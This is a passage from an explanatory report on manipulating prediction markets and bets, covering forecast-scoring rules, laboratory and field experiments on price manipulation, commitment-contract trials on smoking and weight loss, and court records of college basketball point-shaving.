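points. In the example, the honest pair expect 36 points each, and the pair who agree on six days get 16. As with the success bonus, the rule adds a reward for the good outcome to an ordinary accuracy score. Bacon and colleagues note that their main theorem could also be derived from a generalised version of Shi and colleagues' result.

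The same problem occurs in laboratory experiments, where researchers often pay people for a task and then for predicting how well they did. *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2025) discusses a well-known experiment by Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund. In one treatment, subjects did arithmetic in groups of four. The experimenters paid only the top scorer for the arithmetic, but gave a bonus to anyone who correctly guessed her own rank. A subject who did not expect to come first could do badly on purpose, guess that she was last and collect the bonus.

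Pęski and Stewart's remedy builds on the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, a standard tool in experimental economics. A subject states the probability r that her answer to a question is correct, and the experimenter draws a random number z between 0 and 1. If z is above r, she wins a prize with probability z. Otherwise she wins it only if her answer is correct. If the prize is $2 and every z is equally likely, her average payment is 1 + 2r − r² for a correct answer and 1 − r² for a wrong one, the same as under the success bonus.

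The remedy does not work for every question. When a test pays by the number of correct answers, researchers can safely pay subjects to predict their improvement from one part to the next. But if researchers ask whether a subject's score will pass a cutoff, no payment scheme rewards honest answers without distorting how some subjects take the test.

### Limits in practice

The designer of an aligned rule has to know whether the principal hopes for success or failure. Without knowing this, the designer can make the rule safe in both cases only by paying the same for either outcome, whatever the forecaster reports, which leaves no way to reward accuracy. The designer also has to describe the outcome fully. A site manager who earns a bonus for a June opening may skip a fire inspection to get it, and she will still be paid if the rule doesn't measure that harm.

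Public exchanges can't use these rules in their ordinary form because every buyer of an event contract needs a seller, who gains if the event does not happen. An aligned mechanism needs a sponsor who takes the losing side of every bet on success and lets nobody bet on failure. This is feasible for a panel of experts or a company market.

Employers may already be paying part of the bonus if employees' pay or prospects depend on a project's success. An engineer who would lose $1,000 in pay or prospects from a failed project can't profit by sabotaging it to improve an ordinary accuracy score worth up to $100. Google's employees were in roughly this position. Keeping prizes small relative to what forecasters would lose from failure is the cheapest safeguard, but small prizes give them less reason to work at their forecasts.

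Experts may also misreport their forecasts to influence a decision in which they have a stake. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) shows that a principal who knows exactly what an expert stands to gain from a decision can design a payment that offsets that gain. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) considers a principal who knows only a limit on the experts' total stakes. In its example, a city asks experts about the risk of a hurricane before deciding how much to spend on flood barriers. The experts can't affect the weather, but some have ties to builders and others own land that the barriers would spoil.

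Wüthrich and colleagues prove that if the city's decision depends on the experts' beliefs at all, no finite budget can rule out manipulation. The guaranteed minimum distortion is proportional to the experts' outside stakes divided by the budget, so doubling the budget halves it. But if the stakes come from a rational briber, a large enough budget can stop the manipulation completely, because the bribes would cost more than the decision is worth to the briber.

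A forecaster who can bet elsewhere chooses the size of her outside stake. Suppose the engineer whose project has an 80% chance of success buys 100 contracts on its failure for $0.20 each on a public exchange. If she then guarantees failure, she makes $80 on the contracts and loses 64 cents under the aligned rule. Her employer would have to multiply the rule's payments by 125 to cancel that gain, which would bring the expected cost of one honest forecast to $205. She could respond by buying more contracts.

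## Experiments that push prices on purpose

Trading records rarely show who was trying to manipulate a market. Experimenters avoid this problem by paying some traders to mislead the others, or by placing misleading bets themselves. These experiments test the manipulation of prices rather than outcomes, because the traders cannot affect the outcome. In the laboratory, the experimenter draws the outcome at random, and in the field, researchers have bet on horse races, elections and other events they could not influence.

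The results therefore bear only indirectly on outcome manipulation. They indicate how other traders respond to orders that carry no information, which affects what someone planning to fix an event would pay for contracts. They also indicate how easily a false price misleads people who act on it. The instructor-rating market that inspired Chakraborty and Das's model came closer to a direct test, because students bet on ratings that students gave. Commitment contracts, in which people stake money on their own future behaviour, also let the bettor change the result.

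### Laboratory markets that held up

Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published an early test in 2006, using a market that Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder had designed in 1988. An asset pays one of three amounts, chosen at random. Half of the traders learn one of the two amounts it will not pay, and the rest learn the second. No trader knows what the asset will pay, but together they have enough information to work it out.

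*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes an experiment in which Hanson and his colleagues added a bonus for some traders that depended on the median price. This gave those traders a reason to push the price up whatever the asset was worth. The other traders knew the direction of the bias and allowed for it, so the manipulation failed.

This design favoured the honest traders. Each manipulator bore the losses on their own trades, while a higher price benefited all the manipulators, so each would have preferred to leave the expensive buying to the others. Prices may also have been less accurate without manipulation than they seemed. Hanson and his colleagues reproduced Plott and Sunder's 1988 result in sessions without manipulators, but *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) reports that a better-powered replication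 largely failed. If prices contain little information even without manipulators, the manipulators' failure to make them less accurate is weak evidence that markets resist manipulation.

Oprea and several colleagues, again including Hanson and Porter, then added observers who watched the trading and guessed whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. The experimenters chose a target value without regard to the truth and paid the manipulators more when more observers guessed it. The manipulators tried to move the price, but the observers guessed as accurately as they did without manipulators. Here too, the manipulators had to pay for their own bad trades.

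### A manipulator with a third of the money

Deck and colleagues designed their market to favor the manipulator. Eight traders each get 300 units of experimental money and have three minutes to trade an asset that is worth 100 if the event is "black" and nothing if it is "white". Each trader also receives a private hint that is right two times out of three. If six hints point to black and two to white, the odds on black are 2⁶ to 2², or 16 to 1, so a price that reflected all the hints would be about 94.

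Forecasters watch the trading but can't take part. They divide 100 units between black and white, under a payment table that rewards them for matching the split to their beliefs. For example, a forecaster who puts 85 on black receives 71 if the event is black and 15 if it is white. That split is the best choice for a risk-neutral forecaster who thinks black has about an 80% chance.

The manipulator knows the true event before trading starts and has 1,200 units, a third of all the money in the market. His trading profits and losses do not count towards his pay. He earns money only from the forecasters' mistakes, receiving $12.50 per period if they put everything on the wrong event and $6.25 if they split their money evenly. Deck and colleagues had in mind a wealthy terrorist who has chosen his target and is willing to lose money to hide it.

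Without manipulators, the correlation between the average price and the price implied by the hints was 0.69, or 0.59 when traders had 50% more money. With manipulators, it was 0.02, and the average price stayed between 46 and 72 in every period, whatever the hints implied. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2022) reports that inexperienced forecasters' predictions were negatively correlated with the truth, so they would have done better by guessing at random.

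Deck and colleagues found that manipulators mainly affected completed trades, while the outstanding offers to buy and sell remained informative. Even in the sessions without manipulators, the forecasters who earned the most used the balance of these offers as well as the price.

Each of these correlations comes from a single session with one group of eight traders, so the exact figures deserve little weight. In the four periods of the manipulation session when no manipulator was active, the average price was always between 56 and 63, although the hints implied a value of about 6 in one period and at least 80 in the other three. The participants knew that a manipulator might be present but not when, so they may have distrusted even honest trading, though four periods are too few to establish this.

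### The cost of suspicion

Choo and colleagues tested that possibility directly, in a market they designed to work well without manipulators. One of three states is true, and a separate contract on each pays 10 units if that state is true. There are two groups of four traders, and each group learns that a different state is false. After two minutes of trading, four managers look at the transaction prices and vote on a policy. The policy that matches the true state earns each manager 400 units, and either of the other two policies loses her 400. A safe default earns her 100. A manager who wants to maximize her average earnings should therefore vote for a policy only if she is more than 62.5% sure it is right.

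In periods chosen at random, two of the eight traders were manipulators. They gained 1,000 units if the managers adopted the policy for the state that the manipulators knew to be false, and lost 400 if the managers adopted either of the other two. They paid for their own trades, but their starting cash and contracts were worth only 250, so they could afford to trade at a loss. In seven of the fourteen sessions, the experimenters announced whether manipulators were present. In the other seven, the managers and honest traders knew only that there was a 50% chance that manipulators were present.

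| | No manipulators, announced | No manipulators, not announced | Manipulators, announced | Manipulators, not announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state had the highest price | 93% | 95% | 75% | 68% |
| Votes for the right policy | 88% | 71% | 53% | 47% |
| Votes for the safe default | 2% | 13% | 11% | 21% |
| Markets in which the right policy won | 93% | 76% | 59% | 43% |

When there were no manipulators, prices indicated the true state equally well whether or not the managers knew that manipulators were absent. But managers who didn't know were less willing to act on the prices. The fall in their votes for the right policy could arise by chance about 6 or 7 times in 100, and the statistical evidence for the rise in their safe votes is a little stronger.

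These suspicious managers earned an average of 237 units from their votes, but would have earned 374 by always choosing the policy with the highest-priced contract. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because they didn't know their market had no manipulators. Across all the unannounced markets, with and without manipulators, the same strategy would have earned 242 units, still far more than the 100 from the safe default.

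Caution alone can't explain the managers' votes. When the experimenters announced that manipulators were present, 30% of votes went to a policy that did not have the highest price, compared with 8% when they announced that there were none. Managers in markets with manipulators earned less on average than they would have by always choosing the default. Yet when the highest price in these markets was at least four times the next highest, it pointed to the right policy in 25 out of 28 cases. Results varied between groups. In five of the fourteen sessions, choosing the safe default would have earned more than following the prices when manipulators were present.

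The manipulators made an average of 605 units when their presence was announced and 667 when it was not, compared with the 250 they could expect if they did nothing and the managers chose correctly. The policy they wanted won in about a fifth of the markets they traded in. If they had also held contracts on which policy the managers would adopt, they would have been using prices to manipulate an outcome they had bet on.

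The laboratory results differ partly because the manipulators stood to lose different amounts. Hanson and his colleagues made them pay for their trades, Deck and colleagues did not, and Choo and colleagues offered a prize much larger than any trading loss. The results also depend on whether honest traders know which way the manipulators are pushing prices. In Choo and colleagues' market, the four traders outside the manipulators' group saw strong demand for two contracts and couldn't tell which was genuine. In their theoretical model, manipulators can keep prices from revealing the true state but can't push the price of a false state's contract above the true one's. In the experiment, the contract on the false state cost about 5 units, roughly what a trader who couldn't tell which of the two states was true would pay.

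### How a manipulator could improve the price

Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* that a manipulator can leave prices more accurate than they would have been without him. They adapt Albert Kyle's 1985 model, a standard one in finance. A dealer sees the total of all orders but not who placed them, and sets the price at the asset's expected value given that total. Some orders are random. A trader who knows the asset's value can profit because the dealer can't tell his orders from the random ones.

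In Kyle's original version, the informed trader's expected profit is

σs/2,

where σ is the standard deviation of the random orders and s is the standard deviation of the asset's value. Suppose that a contract is worth $0.50 on average, that s is $0.20, and that σ is 100 contracts. Knowing the value is then worth $10. If it costs $15 to find out, nobody will do so. The price stays at $0.50, and its average squared error is 0.04.

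A manipulator now enters the market and wants to bring the price close to some target. The other traders know his average target but not the exact one. The dealer subtracts the push he expects, so the average target has no effect on the price. The unpredictable part of the manipulator's trading works like additional random orders. If it raises σ to 200, knowing the value becomes worth $20, and someone will pay the $15 to learn it. In Kyle's model, the informed trader's orders then cut the squared error in half, to 0.02. The manipulator loses money on average, and his losses help pay for the research that makes the price more accurate.

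This argument depends on several assumptions:

- Other traders expect manipulation and judge its average direction correctly.
- Better information exists, and traders can get it at a cost that the extra profit covers.
- Informed traders have enough money, and enough tolerance for risk, to bet heavily against the manipulator.
- The manipulator's target is unrelated to the true value. Deck and colleagues' manipulators, who knew the truth and were paid to hide it, break this assumption.
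- The manipulator can't change the event and so make the informed traders' bets lose.

None of these laboratory experiments fully tests Hanson and Oprea's argument that manipulation would lead traders to gather more information, because the participants received fixed hints and could not buy better ones. The experiments measure whether prices still reflect information that traders already have.

### Bets that researchers placed in real markets

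In 1998, Colin Camerer published an experiment in which he bet on randomly chosen horses at a racetrack. The track used pari-mutuel betting, in which the winners share a pool of all the stakes and the odds depend on how much money is bet on each horse. Camerer cancelled his bets after about 12 minutes, and their effect on the odds seems to have vanished within about 20. Because cancelling removed his money from the pool, the odds could have stayed distorted only if other bettors had followed him.

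Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf placed 15 bets on two linked Iowa Electronic Markets about the 2000 US presidential election. In their wider review of attempts to manipulate political markets, they concluded that prices nearly always moved at first but soon returned close to their earlier levels. However, fifteen bets are too few to rule out a small lasting effect.

Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi report a much larger test in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they selected 817 markets on Manifold, the play-money site, and randomly assigned each to one of three treatments. They bought "yes" shares until the price rose by 5 percentage points, bought "no" shares until it fell by 5 points, or did nothing. All the questions concerned outside events, and each market had at least ten traders.

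The bets opened a 10-point gap between the average prices of the "yes" and "no" groups. A week later the gap was 7.5 points, so 75% of the push remained. The share remaining was 69% after 30 days and 56% after 60 days. The 60-day estimate has a margin of error of nearly 3 points either way, which keeps it well above zero. Among the 771 markets that were still open, 59% of the push remained. Prices moved back fastest in the first week.

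Some markets resisted the push better than others. The table gives the share of the push that remained after a week.

| Type of market | With this feature | Without it | Probability of so large a difference by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 49% | 81% | 4% |
| Same question on Metaculus, another forecasting site | 53% | 77% | 10% |
| At least the median number of traders | 67% | 83% | 6% |
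| At least the median number of comments | 69% | 84% | 7% |
| At least the median total trading volume | 69% | 81% | 19% |

Of the five comparisons, only the one for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level, though all five are in the direction Rasooly and Rozzi expected. They did not assign these features at random, so markets with more traders may also differ in other ways that make their prices harder to move. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, 63% of the push remained after a week.

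A follow-up experiment suggests that play money does not explain why nobody corrected the prices. In late 2024, Manifold opened some markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi moved the prices of 110 of them by 4 points, spending an average of $15.72 per market. On each of the next six days, the average price was still higher in the markets they had pushed up than in those they had pushed down. Among markets with trading in the previous 24 hours, about 57% of the push remained, compared with 49% in the main experiment. The sample is too small to tell whether that difference is real.

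### Why pushes lasted on Manifold but not at the racetrack

Unlike Camerer's bets, the Manifold bets stayed in place, so they test something different. Under Manifold's automated pricing, a changed price stays where it is until another trader moves it back. A lasting effect could mean that other traders took the new price as evidence, or only that few were paying attention. The large difference between active and quiet markets suggests that inattention explains much of the effect.

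Traders also had little to gain from correcting the prices. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded from their main experiment any market that would have cost more than $2 to move by 5 points, valuing play money at the rate users could convert it into charitable donations. In a market that started at 50%, a trader who recognised the error and undid a $2 push could expect to gain about ten cents. Some questions were due to resolve as late as the end of 2025, so she might wait more than a year to collect, whereas a racetrack bettor gets paid within minutes.

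Traders who do notice an error may correct only part of it. Rasooly and Rozzi simulate a market of eleven equally wealthy, risk-averse traders, whose estimates of an event's probability are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. After an outsider pushes the price from 50% to 55%, trading reverses only about 40% of the move, however long it continues, because each trader would have to take on more risk to push the price back further. More traders bring more money and reverse more of the push. If traders revise their estimates towards the new price, they reverse less of the push, and if they adopt that price as their estimate, they reverse none of it.

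Traders who have an outside source of probabilities depend less on the market price, which would explain why questions that also appeared on Metaculus resisted manipulation better. A voter following the 2000 election could likewise compare the Iowa prices with opinion polls. Racetrack bettors see similar races every day and probably agree on roughly what the odds should be, and in the simulation such agreement makes the price harder to move.

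The size of the push may also affect how long its effect lasts. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that a 5-point move lasted partly because the new price was still plausible, and that a much larger move would look like a mistake. But they kept the size constant within each experiment, so this remains a guess. They also suspect that a given move would last longer in a very large market, where it would cost more to reverse and might seem to come from someone with inside knowledge.

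In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) use a computer simulation to study the effect of large stakes. The simulated bettors update their estimates from noisy signals about an election, while one rich trader has a biased view. He shifts the price in proportion to his share of the market's money, but only temporarily. The distortion is larger and lasts longer when the other bettors learn slowly or follow the price. Smart and colleagues point out that much of the older evidence for accurate prices comes from exchanges that limited each trader to a few thousand dollars, while some newer exchanges accept bets in the millions.

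Active trading makes prices harder to distort, but it can make outcome manipulation more profitable. Suppose someone planning to fix an event buys contracts until the price rises from $0.10 to $0.15. In a quiet market, the price may stay near $0.15, so her next purchase costs more. In an active market, sceptical traders sell until the price is back near $0.10, which lets her buy more contracts at about the original price.

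## Trials of bets on one's own behaviour

A commitment contract is a bet on one's own future behaviour, made in order to change it. For example, a smoker might hand over $100 and get it back only if she stops smoking. Commitment contracts depend on the bettor's power over the outcome, which is a flaw in a prediction market. Researchers can offer these contracts to people chosen at random and compare their later behaviour with that of people who received no offer. Unlike the price experiments, such trials measure how much a stake changes an outcome.

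The smoker pays $100 and can win back at most $100, as if she had bought event contracts at $1 each, so her bet can never meet the profit condition. Economists usually explain her choice by a conflict between her present and future wishes. Today she wants to be a non-smoker by June, but every evening until then she will want a cigarette. Once she has handed over the money, she is like a bettor who has already paid for her contracts. She loses the $100 if she fails to quit, and the contract works if that loss outweighs the discomfort of quitting.

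### Smoking deposits in the Philippines

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a contract of this kind with a bank on the island of Mindanao. Bank staff recruited 2,000 smokers in the street and offered 781 of them, chosen at random, a savings account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. Clients opened it with at least 50 pesos, about $1, and most could have a collector visit weekly to pick up further deposits. After six months, clients took a urine test for nicotine and cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. The bank returned the money if the client passed and gave it to charity if the client failed or missed the test.

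Eighty-three people, or 11% of those offered the contract, signed it. They staked an average of about 550 pesos ($11), roughly a fifth of a month's income. Twenty-nine passed the test and the other 54 lost their money.

Clients could pass the six-month test after only a few days without cigarettes, and they could know its date up to four weeks ahead. Giné and colleagues therefore rely on a second test at 12 months, given at a day or two's notice and with no deposit at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass this test than the control group, whose pass rate was between 9% and 15%. The ranges reflect different assumptions about people who did not take the test. The lowest estimate has a standard error of 1.8 points, so it is barely distinguishable from zero.

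These figures measure the effect of offering the contract, which most people declined. If the offer changed nothing for those who declined, the whole difference comes from the 11% who signed. Dividing 3.4 points by 0.11 gives an effect of about 31 points on the signers, which Giné and colleagues treat as their smallest estimate. They warn that the offer may have influenced people who turned it down.

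The trial's counts suggest that 31 points is too high. Only 21 of the 83 signers (25%) passed the 12-month test, and some of them would probably have quit anyway. Either the offer also led some people to quit without signing, or chance enlarged the difference between the groups.

There is also some doubt about how the bank formed the groups. *Incentives for smoking cessation*, a Cochrane review (Notley, Gentry and colleagues, 2025), rated the trial at high risk of selection bias, meaning that staff might have influenced who went into which group. In the largest wave of recruitment, staff assigned people using a sum based on their birth dates, and could have worked out the result in advance. However, the contract and control groups were similar at the start on 12 of the 13 characteristics measured.

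### Deposits against rewards

*Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (Halpern, French and colleagues, 2015) compared rewards for quitting with deposits of the smokers' own money, among 2,538 employees of the American pharmacy company CVS Caremark and their relatives and friends. One group received only the usual advice and aids. Members of two groups could each earn about $800 for quitting, and members of two others had to deposit $150, which they would get back along with about $650 in rewards if they quit. To count as having quit, participants had to pass saliva tests (or urine tests, if they used nicotine replacement) at 14 days, 30 days and six months.

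| | Usual care | Rewards | Deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the offer | No offer | 90.0% | 13.7% |
| Quit for six months, among everyone assigned | 6.0% | 15.7% | 10.2% |
| Quit for six months, among those who accepted | No offer | 17.1% | 52.3% |
| Estimated effect on those who accepted, against usual care | No offer | 10.7 points | 30.8 points |

A company that wants as many employees as possible to quit smoking would therefore do better to offer rewards, because few people will stake their own money. Those who do stake it quit far more often, but partly because they were already more likely to quit. If the deposits raised their quit rate by 30.8 points, about 21% of them would have quit without any incentive, compared with 6% of people under usual care.

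Halpern and colleagues estimate that, among people who would accept either offer, deposits raised the quit rate by 13.2 percentage points more than rewards did, with a margin of error from 3.1 to 22.8. They attribute the difference to loss aversion, the tendency to do more to avoid losing a sum than to gain it. The estimate depends on how much more likely the depositors were to quit anyway, which the researchers had to infer. Their best estimate is that the depositors' odds of quitting were about 9 times those of people who would accept only rewards. If the ratio is above 12.5, the advantage of deposits is no longer statistically significant.

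Both figures matter for outcome manipulation. The effect of an offer indicates how much a new market might change behaviour across a whole population, most of whom will never bet. But a bookmaker or exchange deals only with people who have chosen to bet, and a disproportionate number of them may be able and willing to change the result.

### Do larger stakes work better?

Notley and colleagues pooled 39 randomised trials, with 18,303 participants, that compared incentives for quitting smoking with no incentives. Most trials offered rewards. About 10 in 100 people quit for at least six months with an incentive, compared with 7 in 100 without one. The effect was almost as large in trials that tested people after the payments had ended. In Halpern and colleagues' trial, by contrast, only the reward groups still had a clear lead over usual care at 12 months.

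The three pooled trials that used participants' own deposits had results similar to the rest. Two larger trials in the review also found little difference between deposits and rewards. In the first, from 2018, 2.9% of people quit with deposits and 2.0% with rewards. In the second, a 2020 trial of 4,190 employees at workplaces around Bangkok, the quit rate was 0.8 percentage points higher in programmes with deposits than in those without. The advantage that Halpern and colleagues found in 2015 may therefore be smaller elsewhere, or limited to the few people willing to risk their own money.

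Notley and colleagues also found no link between the effect and the total on offer, which ranged from $45 to $1,185. They call this comparison crude, since $50 is worth much more in some countries than in others. The comparison is weak evidence of how the same people would respond to stakes ten times as large.

A stake can be too small. In *When Commitment Fails*, a field experiment on savings, low-income clients chose both a savings plan and the penalty for abandoning it. The offer raised savings considerably on average, but 55% of those who signed up defaulted and paid the penalty, possibly because they had chosen penalties too weak to keep them to the plan.

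### Weight loss and exercise

The evidence on weight loss is more limited. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Employer Matching of Deposit Contracts* (Kullgren, Troxel and colleagues, 2016) tested whether obese employees would stake more and lose more weight if their employer matched their deposits. With 132 participants, the trial could reliably detect only large differences. *Game of Stones*, a trial of weight-loss incentives for men, cites earlier evidence that deposit contracts work while the incentives are in place, and adds that people on low incomes may not be able to afford a deposit.

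Far more people have signed weight-loss contracts online than have joined trials, but they chose whether to stake money. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reported on one analysis of such contracts in which people who staked nothing lost 3.4% of their body weight. People who staked money lost more, but they may simply have been more determined. If the signer failed, some contracts sent the money to an "anticharity", a cause the signer opposed, such as the National Rifle Association for a supporter of gun control. People with these contracts lost no more weight than people whose money would go to a charity they liked.

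*Physical activity after commitment lotteries* describes a trial with overweight adults at six company gyms. The organisers drew winners from all participants, but winners could claim the prize only if they had met their goal of two gym visits a week. Participants therefore risked losing a prize rather than their own money. One group had weekly draws for 13 weeks, a second had the same draws and another after 26 weeks, and a control group had none. In the second half of the year, after the lotteries had ended, the second group met their goals less often than before but still more often than the control group. The group with only weekly draws did no better than the control group. Weight fell slightly in all three groups, so the extra gym visits had no visible effect on it.

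### Passing the test without changing the habit

The simplest way to win a bet on one's own behaviour without changing it is to bet on something one would have done anyway. Non-smokers could claim to smoke and collect the reward for quitting, so Halpern and colleagues warned applicants of random checks and asked 150 participants for a sample at the start. Nine tested negative and 21 sent no sample, so up to a fifth of the 150 may not have been smokers. Allowing for this hardly changed the estimated effects. The Philippine bank paid no interest, partly to discourage non-smokers from opening an account just for the free collection service.

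Online contracts give people more opportunity to set easy targets and report false results. *Association between monetary deposits and weight loss in online commitment contracts* covers 3,857 people who chose their own goals and deadlines and reported their own weight each week. Someone with money at stake could aim to lose a single pound, or could manipulate the settlement by lying about their weight.

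Bettors can also cheat by changing their behaviour only for the test. A smoker can abstain for a few days, and a dieter can fast or drink very little before a weigh-in. The bettor then meets the bet's condition without making a lasting change. In the Philippines, 15 of the 29 clients who won back their deposits did not pass the surprise test six months later. Some had probably quit and relapsed. One client, who worked in a bar, said that fear of losing her savings had kept her from smoking, and that she started again after a year. Others may never have stopped for more than a few days, and the test results don't show which clients belong to which group.

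Organisers have several defences:

- They can test without warning, or test several times, as Halpern and colleagues did.
- They can treat a missed test as a failure, so that avoiding the test does not save the deposit.
- They can have someone else check the result. The commercial site stickK, for example, lets users name a referee to confirm their reports. (Karlan was president of stickK when he published the Philippine trial.) A referee who is also a friend may be lenient.
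- They can pay for a daily activity that is harder to leave until the last minute. *The effectiveness of a monetary reimbursement model for weight reduction* studied 2,803 users of the diet app Noom who had to log their food three times a day for 16 weeks. The 56% who managed it lost 3.0% of their weight, compared with 2.1% for the others, but more motivated users would be likely both to keep the log and to lose weight.

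Who receives a lost deposit also matters, because a referee who kept the money would have a reason to fail someone who had quit. In the Philippines, the bank tested its clients but gave forfeited deposits to charity, so it had no such reason.

### When other people profit from failure

A standard commitment contract lets people bet only on their own success, much as Shi and colleagues' aligned rules do for forecasters. One of Halpern and colleagues' deposit programmes instead let members profit from one another's failure. Smokers in groups of six each staked $150, and the organisers added $450 per member. At each of three tests, those who had quit shared $1,200. If only two members had quit, each received $600, but if one of them relapsed before the next test, the other would collect the whole $1,200.

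Halpern and colleagues told members about their rivals so that they would picture someone else profiting from their failure, but kept the descriptions anonymous so that nobody could undermine a competitor. Quit rates were similar to those in the deposit programme without rivals. Because members could not find one another, the trial can't show whether they would have interfered if they could.

Public markets on a person's behaviour usually identify that person and let anyone bet against her, as Manifold's play-money markets on personal goals do. Prices for success on those markets ran slightly high, so strangers who bet on failure had a slight advantage without interfering. A friend or colleague could help cause the failure, for instance by offering a cigarette to someone who is trying to quit. It is unclear how often this happens, if at all.

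A person can also bet on her own failure, which a commitment contract never allows. If traders put a student's chance of finishing her thesis by Friday at 90%, she can buy 1,000 contracts on missing the deadline for $100, stop writing and collect $1,000. People have traded on their own conduct with real money on public exchanges. The former US congressman George Santos, for example, traded on whether he would attend an event.

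### From quitting smoking to fixing a match

The smoking trials show that money can change an outcome the bettor controls, even when the stake is modest and the change is hard to make. But most participants already wanted the outcome they were betting on. In the Philippines, 86% of those who signed had said they wanted to stop smoking at some point in their lives. A tennis player who considers losing on purpose, by contrast, would usually rather win. No trial in this section offered people money to harm someone else, so the results don't indicate how many would accept.

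The sums were also small compared with what a fixer might earn. The typical stake was $11 in the Philippines and $150 in the American trial. Even with the added rewards, a successful American participant could expect only about $800.

The trials may understate the danger of manipulation in one respect. Most of the Philippine clients lost their deposits because quitting an addiction is hard, however much they wanted the money back. A tennis player who has decided to take money for a double fault can nearly always serve one, because it takes no willpower or skill.

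## Match-fixing and spot-fixing in the court record

Gamblers pay athletes to play badly, and criminal cases have revealed in some detail how they did it and how much they paid. Match-fixing means arranging the result or winning margin of a contest, while spot-fixing means arranging a single play or statistic and leaving the result open. Several of the American cases below are unfinished. An indictment contains only prosecutors' allegations, and a guilty plea establishes the guilt only of the defendant who enters it, so a gambler's admission to bribing players does not convict the players.

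### From recruitment to payout

In January 2026, federal prosecutors in Philadelphia charged 26 people over fixed basketball games in China and at American colleges. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *26 People Charged in Alleged Bribery and Point-Shaving Scheme*, more than 39 college players on more than 17 teams fixed or tried to fix more than 29 games. Jalen Smith, who recruited many of the players, has since pleaded guilty.

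The fixers needed both bettors with money and people whom players trusted. Smith trained players for professional scouting events, and the group also included former players and a former coach. They offered players $10,000 to $30,000 a game and looked for those who could earn about that much or less from legal endorsements. A star with large endorsement deals would presumably have cost more to bribe because he had more to lose.

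*United States of America v. Corey Hines* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026), the charging document against a guard at Alabama State University, describes a single fix from start to finish. Prosecutors say that in early December 2024 a teammate told Hines that a fixer, whose description matches Smith's, was offering players about $10,000 to fix games. Hines and three teammates agreed. On a video call, the fixer explained that their next opponent, Southern Mississippi, was favoured by about six points and had to win by more than that.

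Shortly before the game, the fixer tried to bet $50,000 on Southern Mississippi at a casino in Kentucky, but the casino let him stake only $860. Alabama State was winning 33–30 at half-time, and one of its players said they were having trouble losing because Southern Mississippi was "so bad". Southern Mississippi went on to win 81–64. The fixer promised to fly in with the players' money but never paid them.

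Suppose each of the four players was to receive $10,000, and only if the fix worked. Bets of this kind usually pay $100 for every $110 staked, which amounts to buying $1 contracts at about $0.524. A $50,000 stake buys 95,455 of them. The cost c in the profit condition is then $40,000 multiplied by q, the chance that the fix succeeds, so the scheme pays when

95,455(q − 0.524) > 40,000q,

or when q is above about 90%. That is a demanding target for a team that was ahead at half-time. With $200,000 staked at the same odds, the fixer would need a success rate of only about 59%. With $860 staked, he could win at most $782, so he would have lost heavily by paying the players.

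This is why fixers spread their bets. The Philadelphia group used many bookmakers, online and in casinos, which let them stake more in total and made the scheme harder to notice. Some of those who lost money to them were ordinary bettors who had backed the other side.

The scheme's totals suggest that many fixes failed. KSL's *Fixer in lucrative NCAA basketball betting scheme sentenced to 6 years* reports that the group placed more than $3 million in fraudulent bets, and that Smith must repay $1.1 million, the amount prosecutors said the scheme cost betting companies. At standard odds, $3 million in winning bets would have earned about $2.7 million. If the $1.1 million was the group's net gain, only about 72% of the money was on the winning side. This estimate is rough because some bets may have had other odds and the repayment may not cover every loss. The group also had to pay several hundred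 thousand dollars in bribes out of its winnings.

A fixer can make more money by not paying the players what he promised, since they can't sue him for an illegal payment. But unpaid players have little reason to help him again or to keep quiet.

### Why a margin is easier to sell than a defeat

The Alabama State players were manipulating the margin for money, a practice known as point-shaving. Bookmakers set a point spread, the margin by which they expect the favourite to win. A bet on the favourite pays only if it wins by more than the spread. A favourite's players can therefore cheat and still win the game, as long as they win by less than the spread. An underdog's players are likely to lose anyway, and need only lose by more than the spread.

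The spread also gives the fixer a better price. If the final margin varies around a six-point spread with a standard deviation of 11 points, which is roughly typical of college basketball, the underdog loses about 71% of the time. A fixer who arranged only for the underdog to lose would pay about $0.71 for a contract worth $1, earning about 41 cents per dollar staked, compared with about 91 cents for a successful bet on the margin.

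The Philadelphia fixers mostly approached players on underdog teams, whose heavy defeats would arouse little suspicion. They often fixed only the first half of a game, so the players could still try to win in the second.

Even so, a fix can fail because bribed players do not control their opponents. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Jalen Smith Pleads Guilty to Bribery and Point-Shaving Scheme* describes a March 2024 game that was tied around half-time. Smith texted the player he had bribed that the player was supposed to be losing and was costing Smith money. Bribing several players on a team makes failure less likely, but it costs more and increases the number of people who might talk.

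One dominant scorer can make a large difference to a game. Antonio Blakeney averaged 32 points a game for the Jiangsu Dragons in the Chinese league. He scored 11 in a March 2023 game that prosecutors say he helped fix, and his team lost 127–96 when the spread was 11.5 points. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the fixers had bet $198,300 on the opponents at a casino in Philadelphia, though Mondaq, a legal news site, puts the figure at $168,300. Prosecutors also say that one of the fixers later left nearly $200,000 in cash bribes and proceeds from the scheme in Blakeney's storage unit.

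Players face very different penalties from organisers. Smith received six years in prison, in a sentence that also covered a gun offence. Dyquavion Short, a former University of New Orleans guard, received one day in prison and two years of supervised release (Tupikova, 2026, *Dyquavion Short Sentenced in NCAA Point-Shaving Case*). So short a sentence may do little to deter a player with no professional career ahead of him from taking a $10,000 bribe, although a criminal record will also harm him.

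### The Bochum football trials

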